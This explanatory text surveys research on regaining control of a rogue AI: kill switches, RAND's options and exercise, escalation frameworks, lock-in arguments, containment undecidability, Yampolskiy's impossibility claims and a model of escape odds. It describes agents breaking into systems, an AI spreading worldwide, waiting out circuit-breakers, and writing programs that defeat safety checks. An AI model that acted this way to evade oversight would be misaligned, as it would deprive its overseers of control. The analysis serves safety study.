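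Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors detect sabotage than into automatic shutdown. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials for a single request or for a whole company account. A bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July would require large developers to have technical means of throttling their AI, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

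The measures at OpenAI and MuleSoft work on agents that run on a company's own computers or need credentials that someone can revoke. An agent running a copied model on somebody else's hardware might not need the company's computers or any such credentials.

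## Plans for stopping an AI that has spread across the world

OpenAI could switch off its agents in July 2026 because they ran on its own computers. If an AI system copied itself to computers in dozens of countries, no single company or government could switch off every copy. Nobody has faced such a system, so plans for stopping one are based on engineering estimates, tabletop exercises and comparisons with other emergencies.

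*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, threatens people on a large scale, and can keep running without human maintainers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, chose measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He therefore left out cutting the power to particular data centres, although he expects local steps like that to be an important part of any response. He told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios, people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

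### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. The pulse creates a voltage in any wire it passes. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long picks up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which can destroy small components.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it to a tenth of its strength, so the same wire would pick up only 50 volts. Large data centres may have especially good shielding, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse.

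A higher explosion affects a larger area, but more weakly. The effect reaches peak strength on the ground only if the warhead explodes below about 100 kilometres. Even then, only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Iceland, receives more than three-quarters of the peak. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 warheads, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

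The pulses would also knock out power and telephone networks that people need to survive and to fight the AI. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, the pulses might harm people more than they harmed the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate. Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, a reason that would not apply to an alarm showing 150.

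Far fewer warheads would be enough if people knew where the AI was running. But as Vermeer points out, they could then cut the power there instead.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and to keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

The internet consists of about 200,000 networks that exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If the largest international networks all withdrew their lists at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But to do this, the US government would need to control almost all of these large networks at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically.

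The domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses, looks easier to stop. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for people's convenience.

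Physically disconnecting networks would be harder to get around but also much harder to carry out. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some traffic.

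Even a partial shutdown could slow the AI's spread. The 700 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1 take just over nine minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, but about six and a half days at 10 megabits per second. Messages between copies are much smaller, so existing copies could keep coordinating over slow connections.

Shutting down the internet would do great harm, because banks, emergency services and power stations rely on it. It would also leave every existing copy of the AI in place, and people would have to find and delete the copies without using the internet. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm faced the same problem on a much smaller scale.

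### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's remaining option is specialised AI that would spread from computer to computer, as the rogue AI does. One type, called *digital vermin*, would multiply and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. The other, a *hunter/killer AI*, would search for and delete copies of the rogue AI.

This would damage infrastructure less than the other measures, and Vermeer considers it more likely to work, although nobody has built either type. His main doubt is that a hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, and people could then lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it obedient might make it too weak to win. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered devices.

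Side effects are a realistic worry, because a much simpler program has already caused them. In August 2003 an unknown author released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster exploited. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin an off switch, but he notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

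Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably not stop an AI that had spread worldwide, which makes prevention even more important. His conclusion applies to one country acting alone and in a hurry, not to governments acting together. He thinks that planning with other countries in advance could make better options available.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people handled such a crisis in an exercise. RAND ran the two-hour scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played senior officials advising the president.

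The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

Participants wanted very different responses to the attack depending on who was responsible. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI had acted on its own, they needed China's help to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China in the first week could therefore lose them the help they needed in the second. Participants in all four runs said a back channel to China on rogue AI would help, if the two governments set it up before a crisis.

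Shutting systems down was difficult for more practical reasons. Participants did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could switch off only those, or how to get the companies that owned them to cooperate. They wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the networks it would use to coordinate a response. Some participants wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

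Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Part of the reason is that the agents in the scenario had already spread worldwide by the time participants learned about them. The exercise therefore gives no evidence about how likely such a spread is, or whether people could stop it earlier.

The uncertainty about who was responsible is more realistic. In July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were in its systems, but it could shut them out anyway. Participants in the exercise also looked for steps that would be useful regardless of who the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

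### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes a way to choose among such measures in advance for losses of control that are extremely hard but not impossible to reverse. The choice depends on whether an AI is working against the people trying to regain control.

Control can also be lost by accident, without any AI intending it. For example, many AI systems might react to each other so quickly that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Separating the systems stops the failure, so Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit-breakers*, which act automatically when some measurement passes a preset limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings become unsafe. Circuit-breakers give people time to act, which addresses the danger Charles Perrow saw in tightly coupled systems.

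In an *adversarial* loss, an AI deliberately undermines human control. It might wait for a circuit-breaker to reset, or learn to stay just below the limit that triggers it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each kept in force until people verify that the threat is gone.

Both approaches work by cutting an AI off from something it needs. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure, roughly in order of how much harm people would suffer from a shutdown, starting with the least:

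1. Data centres
2. Networks
3. Autonomous robots
4. Production
5. Power generation and distribution

He thinks an advanced AI needs all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. He then sorts measures into three classes:

| Class | Circuit-breakers for accidental losses | Escalation for adversarial losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no restriction of infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, human approval at checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, defensive AI |
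| 1: substantial restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutdown of power and production |

Class 0 measures were enough in July 2026, but the incident doesn't fit neatly into either column. The agents broke in deliberately but mostly did not try to prevent their removal. Responders may therefore not know at first which approach to use. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not cover detection.

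Class 2 measures could affect billions of people by interrupting medical care and supplies of food and water. Gruetzemacher suggests that people should use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measures would do. But leaders would have to decide before they knew either figure. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a threat is real, and that a real threat would cause damage *D*. A shutdown costs *C* and stops a real threat with probability *q*. On average, it prevents more damage than it causes if

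*pqD* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*qD*).

If *D* is 20 times *C* and a shutdown works half the time, leaders should act once they think the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If better preparation halves *C*, the threshold falls to 5%.

This is one reason Gruetzemacher wants governments to invest in resilience, including food supplies, medicine and backup power. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know people will survive it. He also argues that a credible threat of shutdown could deter an AI from trying to take control.

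Preparation that can make it possible, though costly, to stop an otherwise unstoppable AI is also a form of resilience. For example, engineers could build robots whose hardware stops them from working unless a human-controlled system regularly renews their permission. An AI that took over a robot factory would then still depend on people. Gruetzemacher admits that identifying every such dependency would be a huge task, and that it is unclear who could manage it.

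Even after a successful shutdown, dormant copies of the AI could start again when people reconnected the networks. One surviving copy would be enough to make the shutdown fail, as it would the recall of a published model. According to Gruetzemacher, the only sure remedy is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the computers and networks would be almost as sure, but he doubts that anyone would do it except after a near-existential disaster.

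### Safeguards that even a superintelligence might not break

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest building defences on limits from mathematics, information theory and physics that no amount of intelligence can overcome. They present this as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect protection. They expect each layer of defence to force an attacker to use time, computing power or energy, and to make detection more likely.

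In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, send a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add more layers of protection, such as keeping their keys offline and using encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The last layer is a *one-time pad*, a list of random numbers as long as the message. Alice moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the next number on the list, going from Z back to A where necessary, and Bob moves it back by the same number.

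Suppose AIvan intercepts the coded word QJX. For every possible three-letter message, exactly one key produces QJX, and all keys are equally likely. QJX therefore gives AIvan no reason to prefer "YES" to any other three letters. However intelligent AIvan is, it can learn only the length of the message from QJX.

That result is a theorem, so no observation could refute it. But it applies only if the key is random, used only once and kept secret, and whether those conditions hold is an empirical question. Soviet intelligence relied on one-time pads in the 1940s, but the producers had printed some pages twice, which let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

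Critics of the hypothesis reply that people are the weak point. Human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards meant to stop a superintelligence. The Stuxnet worm reached computers at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives that people carried in.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider persuasion an unreliable form of attack, since anyone who refuses may report the attempt. They suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. If an AI has an independent 30% chance of persuading each of five people, its chance of persuading all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. But if one forged order could fool all five, the chance may be close to 30%. The protection therefore depends on how differently the five people think, what information they share, and how persuasive AI can become.

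The critics also think institutions would be too slow. Experts would have to keep rechecking safeguards as AI improved, and it could take years to protect all the weapons, water supplies, laboratories and vehicles an AI might misuse. Governments that doubt the danger are unlikely to pay for this. An AI might also invent a kind of attack that nobody had prepared for.

These objections are strongest if a superintelligence appears suddenly. If AI improves more slowly, there is time to replace weak systems. Even the critics see a great advantage in doing so, because safeguards around power stations and weapons would help against any AI, including a published model that a criminal had altered.

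### Why a loss might outlast any tyranny

People have often lost control of their governments to tyrants and later regained it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove several of the reasons why tyrannies end. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The argument is about what AGI would make possible, and it applies to human regimes that use AI as well as to an AI that has taken power. In outline:

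1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed statement of goals without errors.
2. AI systems could interpret those goals faithfully and pursue them.
3. Such systems would not age, and exact copies could replace them, so their goals need not change from one generation to the next.
4. An institution made of such systems could become strong enough to defeat every rival and rebellion.
5. It could therefore preserve its goals for millions of years or longer.

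The premise about storage is well supported. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals and regularly corrects each digit to match the majority. If a digit in one copy has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming wrong between checks, the chance that the same digit is wrong in at least two copies is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. More copies would reduce this chance further.

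Interpreting a text faithfully is much harder than preserving it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries, because people can copy them unchanged. But people can interpret the same text differently. In 1896 the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation was compatible with the Fourteenth Amendment, and in 1954 it ruled that segregated schools violated the same amendment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also preserving the AI systems that interpret the text, and restoring them from saved copies if they begin to change.

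This works only if the original interpreters are faithful, and the incidents of 2026 show that developers cannot yet reliably make agents do what the developers intend. An AI that had taken power would have a similar problem if it tried to build a more capable successor, which might have other goals. It could avoid this problem by never changing, but then it might cope badly with unforeseen situations.

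If AI systems can be faithful, the premise about ageing and succession is plausible, because a regime run by AI might never need a successor. By contrast, Spain held free elections within two years of the death of its dictator, Francisco Franco, in 1975. Even if each new ruler has a 90% chance of continuing the old policy, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten successions.

Tyrants also depend on people who can change their minds. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to ensure in AI supporters than in human ones. However, AI supporters that were identical copies would share the same flaws, so an error or attack that made one disloyal could make them all disloyal.

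The premise about rivals is the least certain, and some definitions obscure it. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel has defined values as locked in if the world has a single highest decision-making agency, run by AGI, whose values do not change. Such an agency locks in its values by definition, but whether one could arise and defeat all opposition is an empirical question.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated the Earth would not rule forever, because it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. To have even a 50% chance of lasting just a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million. No historical record could show that an institution is that stable, so the evidence would have to come from how it is built.

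Even supporters of the argument express doubts. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his own main discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions among several mechanisms that people are fairly likely to develop within our lifetimes, but its author is "not very confident" that such events will happen.

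A loss of control could be irreversible without lasting for millions of years. If a regime resisted every attempt to remove it and then collapsed by itself after 500 years, about 20 generations would have lived under it with no means of regaining control. The argument for worry therefore requires only an AI that can defeat human opposition for long enough, not perfect storage or goals that never change, which makes the premise about rivals the most important one.

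## The theorem that containment cannot be computed

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to use the limits of mathematics to contain an AI, but other computer scientists have argued that those limits rule out containment. Their argument rests on a result about ordinary programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without end. The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that correctly determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input.

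Running the program settles the question only if it stops. A program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. Suppose a program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. People have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program stops.

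Turing showed that no procedure solves the halting problem for every program. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a short proof:

1. Suppose a program called *Halts* does solve it.
2. Use *Halts* to write another program, *Contrary*, which takes the text of any program as its input. *Contrary* asks *Halts* whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, *Contrary* runs forever. If the answer is no, *Contrary* stops.
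3. Now give *Contrary* its own text. If *Halts* predicts that it will stop, it runs forever. If *Halts* predicts that it will run forever, it stops.
4. *Halts* is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that more computing power cannot remove the contradiction, but that individual cases may still be solvable. For example, a program that adds two numbers clearly stops.

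### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to dangerous machines. They had first circulated the argument in 2016. It concerns two procedures that a perfect guard would need:

- *Harm(R, D)* answers whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people.
- *Control(R, D)* lets *R* run on *D* if it would harm nobody, and blocks it otherwise.

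The proof shows that *Harm* cannot exist:

1. Suppose *Harm* always gives a correct answer in a finite time, for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a program called *HaltHarm* that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. The sealed computation harms nobody. *HaltHarm* therefore harms people if it reaches the second instruction, which happens only if *T* stops.
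4. So *Harm* answers "yes" about *HaltHarm* exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
5. *Harm* would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which is impossible.

A *Control* procedure that worked in some other way would not help, because anyone could learn the answer *Harm* would have given by watching whether *Control* blocked the program.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program, and that the state of the world it receives as input may contain any program. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

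The core of the argument dates to 1953, when Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same trick of running an arbitrary computation first. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from Rice's theorem that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that the theorem covers only what a program computes, not how. For example, a checker can easily count a program's internal states. This objection weakens the inference about recognising superintelligence, but the proof about harm does not depend on Rice's theorem.

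### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not require an intelligent program. *HaltHarm* has only two instructions. The theorem applies equally to spreadsheets and phone apps, which people use every day without a general test for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, but they say people are rightly confident that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machines that learn are harder to predict. They may well be right, but this does not follow from the theorem.

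The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that an operating system does what its specification requires.

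CSER mainly objects to the assumption about superintelligence. A machine that can run any program need not do so, and its designers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but nobody concludes that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. If an AI runs whatever program it receives and lets that program act on the world, deciding which inputs are dangerous is as hard as the halting problem, but the proof no longer applies if the AI runs such programs only in isolation and for a limited time.

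The result also depends on what "contained" means. For Alfonseca and colleagues, a machine is containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. In the ordinary sense, containment means keeping a system from affecting the world in ways its operators have not allowed, and a strategy that blocks everything achieves that. The theorem rules out only a strategy that never makes a mistake in either direction, so it still allows for one that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones too.

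In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what such a cautious guard can do. The Linux operating system already has one, a checker called eBPF that accepts extensions only if it can prove them safe. Another method, *proof-carrying code*, requires every program to arrive with a proof that a computer can check. Both reject some safe programs, and a cautious guard can reject many. In one experiment on very small model programs, the simplest rule rejected any program that contained a forbidden instruction, even one the program would never carry out. This rule let no harmful programs through, but it accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states and only 47.3% of those with five.

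Most programs are much easier to judge than *HaltHarm*. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% eventually carried out a forbidden instruction. Among the longest programs, a test that covered only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the harmful ones. A 32-step test missed 0.2%, and a test of 128 steps or more missed none. The difficult cases are programs written to defeat the test, for example by waiting until it is over.

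An AI trying to escape might write such programs. A cautious guard would reject them, because it rejects any program it cannot confirm is safe. The AI could then escape only if people abandoned caution because they wanted the work that the guard was blocking.

Englert and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They recommend that makers of autonomous machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The maker then has to find the proof, and the regulator only has to check it. But somebody must first write a specification that defines harm. In the theorem, harm is a single instruction that everyone can recognise, but in practice the same email might be a helpful reminder or part of a fraud. If the definition of harm is wrong, the proof does not show that the machine is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues also think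 formal proofs are too limited for a machine that has to deal with epidemics or poverty.

### Finite computers

The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so for them the problem is solvable in principle. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* states. If it receives nothing from outside and runs for more than 2^*m* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. An observer who has seen no harm by that point therefore knows there will never be any.

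In practice, nobody can wait that long. Even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, have

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A laptop has billions of bits. Pérez-Acle proves that no clever shortcut works for every program. Any checker that is always right must take roughly 2^*m* steps on some programs, and it needs about as much memory as the programs it judges.

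A time limit helps more. If a program may run for only an hour, a guard can run it in isolation for an hour and see what it does. No checker that is always right can be much faster in every case, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. But an hour in isolation shows only how the program responds to the inputs it receives there. An AI agent on the internet keeps reading new pages and messages, and the guard cannot test every combination of them in advance. Operators can instead block forbidden actions as the agent attempts them, without having to predict them.

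### Yampolskiy's wider case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the containment theorem is one of many reasons to think that people cannot control advanced AI. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!":

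| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because exercise would do the passenger good |

Explicit control leaves people in charge but exposes them to their own bad orders. Delegated control may protect them, but the machine decides. The other two kinds of control each give up some human authority and some protection. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

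He also uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. An AI ordered to disobey cannot obey, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but no person can follow that order either. A machine that reported the contradiction and waited could still be under control in the usual sense, since people could direct, correct and stop it.

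Yampolskiy acknowledges that the theorems he cites have limits. He writes that safety researchers "correctly argue that we don't have to deal with an arbitrary AI", because people can design a particular one to be safe, but he doubts that they will. About 10,000 people attended a leading AI conference, but at most about 100 attended its safety workshop. He reasons that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as others, they have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance that it won't be designed to be safe from the start.

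This is an empirical argument about who will build AI, and the figure is weak evidence because attendance at a workshop is a poor measure of how much a company cares about safety. Even an AI built by people who ignore safety is not a random program. The way companies make AI models today gives his worry better support. They train a model on data instead of writing its rules by hand, so even developers who care about safety cannot read its future behaviour from its code. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ safety researchers, and both were surprised by their agents in 2026.

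One reply accepts all of Yampolskiy's impossibility results and denies that people need what they rule out. He sets out to show that people cannot have both safety and control with 100% certainty. Nobody has that certainty about bridges or medicines either. Yampolskiy answers that partial safety is not good enough when a single failure could end humanity. Even a tiny error rate can add up. If a checker wrongly approves one catastrophic action in every billion decisions, and makes a billion independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

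1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63%.

This is a strong reason not to rely on one checker, but it does not show that control is impossible. Several independent safeguards can greatly reduce the error rate, and people can correct many errors before they become catastrophes. Yampolskiy accepts that a compromise between capability and control could be very beneficial with only limited risk. The disagreement is about how small the risk can become, and a theorem about perfect control cannot settle that.

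### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Yampolskiy also appeals to a law from cybernetics. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) wrote in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that "only variety can destroy variety". To keep something constant, a regulator needs a different response for each disturbance that it has to treat differently.

Suppose a dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and should always point to 0. Vibration moves it forward by anything from 0 to 5 positions. An operator can see where it is, but can turn it back only by certain amounts:

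| Turns the operator can make | Positions where the dial may end up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 0 or 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0 |

With six disturbances and two responses, at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 outcomes remain. An operator needs six responses to always return the dial to 0, and thinking harder does not help one who has only two.

Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because it could act in more ways than they could model or respond to. But the law of requisite variety counts only the disturbances that get through and need different responses. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to act. If a spring pulls the dial from positions 1 and 2 back to 0, and from 4 and 5 back to 3, an operator who can make only two different turns can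 always return it to 0. A bacterium survives in a complicated environment with just two actions, moving at random more often or less often.

A locked door is a buffer against millions of different plans for getting through it. Similarly, if people only want a machine to stop, cutting the power can end many kinds of misbehaviour with a single response. They need a much greater variety of responses to direct it in useful work, and another response if it has found a second power supply. Chin and colleagues point out that requisite variety includes having enough physical power to intervene and being able to do so often enough. The law of requisite variety is a matter of counting, so no observation could refute it, but it is an empirical question how many of an AI's possible actions need a separate response.

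### Uncontrollable by definition

A simpler argument dispenses with computer science altogether. Yampolskiy quotes one writer who describes superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints created by human designers". In outline, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence exceeds people at everything.
2. Evading human control is one of the things people can do.
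3. A superintelligence therefore exceeds people at evading human control.
4. Therefore people cannot control it.

Taken literally, the first premise describes something that cannot exist. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, or learn more than the length of a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad. If Fox is right that the laws of physics allow no machine to compute more than a Turing machine can, a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem either. It would therefore have no general test for whether a successor it built would turn against it. The usual definition avoids these counterexamples because it covers only "virtually all domains". But then evading control might be one of the exceptions, so the third step no longer follows.

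Even if the third step is true, the fourth does not follow from it. A system that exceeds people at evading control would do better than a person in the same position, but it could still fail. The world's best escape artist is better at escaping than any prison guard, but may still be unable to get out of a locked cell.

A defender can close the gap in the argument by defining a superintelligence as a system that no human constraint could hold, but this makes the conclusion true by definition. If people kept a brilliant machine under control for a century, the defender would have to say that it was not really a superintelligence. The definition does not show whether anyone can build a machine that no human constraint could hold.

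The argument therefore depends on two empirical premises, that such a system can exist and people will build it, and that its skill would outweigh its opponents' resources and head start. People would begin with control of the data centres and power stations, and could study the system before giving it any access to the world. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, think that control may be nearly impossible if the difference in intelligence is large *and* the system is trying to escape. They add that its designers have one key advantage because they decide its goals. The incidents of 2026 show that developers cannot yet set those goals reliably.

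A simple model shows why greater skill alone does not decide the contest. Suppose each escape attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If it fails, people notice with probability *d* and shut the system down for good. Otherwise it tries again. Its chance of ever escaping is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

If an attempt works 1% of the time and people notice half of the failures, the system has about a 2% chance of escaping. If they notice only 1% of the failures, the chance rises to about 50%, even with the same success rate per attempt. Greater intelligence would probably raise the success rate *s* and lower the detection rate *d*, while better barriers and monitoring would do the reverse. Nobody has measured either rate for a system far more capable than people, though chess shows how much material a stronger player can give up and still win.

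## Chess, Go and the ceiling set by the rules of a game

A board game has fixed rules and a clear result, so people can sometimes work out exactly where its ceiling is and how close human players have come to it. Strong chess programs also play people after starting without some of their own pieces, which shows how large an advantage the weaker side needs.

### Working backwards from the end

Suppose two players share a pile of five counters. They take turns to remove one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The easiest way to find the best play is to start from the end of the game:

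| Counters left | Player to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wins | Takes the last counter |
| 2 | Wins | Takes both |
| 3 | Loses | Must leave 1 or 2, and the opponent then wins |
| 4 | Wins | Takes 1, leaving 3 |
| 5 | Wins | Takes 2, leaving 3 |

The first player can therefore force a win by taking two counters. The second player, however intelligent, can win only if the first makes a mistake.

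This method is *backward induction*. It works for any game that must end after a limited number of moves and has *perfect information*, meaning that both players always know the whole position. Count a win for the first player as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The rules give the value of every final position. For earlier positions,

value = the highest value among the positions one move later, if the first player is to move,

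value = the lowest value among them, if the second player is to move.

Repeating this step eventually gives a value for the starting position, which is the best result each side can force. This works for chess because its rules end a game after enough repetitions of a position, or after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. So chess has a ceiling, even though nobody has calculated it. The ceiling's existence is a theorem that no observation could refute, but the theorem doesn't show how close people are to the ceiling.

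Noughts and crosses is a draw with perfect play, and a careful child can always get one. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) proved that draughts, which Americans call checkers, is also a draw with perfect play. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. They did not have to examine every position, because proving that a player can force a draw requires finding only one good reply to each move the opponent might make.

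People had already come close to perfect draughts. The champion Marion Tinsley lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007) recounts that in 1992 he beat Chinook, the program that later played a key role in the proof. He won four games, lost two and drew 33. The confident argument is therefore right that the best people are near the ceiling in draughts.

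### How far people are from perfect chess

Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions, far too many for the method that worked for draughts. The headroom has to be estimated from results, and the usual measure is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player's average score per game will be

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, this is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

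The highest-rated human chess players in March 2026 were Magnus Carlsen, at 2840, and Hikaru Nakamura, at 2810, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). In May, CCRL (2026), which tests chess programs (engines), rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. If the two rating scales are comparable, the 952-point gap means Carlsen would score about 0.4% of the possible points against Stockfish.

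Human and engine ratings are not really comparable, because each group is rated on games among its own members. Even a single engine's rating depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one form of chess with shuffled starting positions and at 4093 in another. But no plausible correction would bring the best human players level with the best engines.

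The distance from the best engines to perfect play is harder to judge. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, observes that engines' ratings have been levelling off somewhere above 3,500, and thinks intelligence in general may have a similar limit. Draws suggest a narrower explanation. Suppose a perfect player never lost to today's best engine but won only one game in ten and drew the rest. It would score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of

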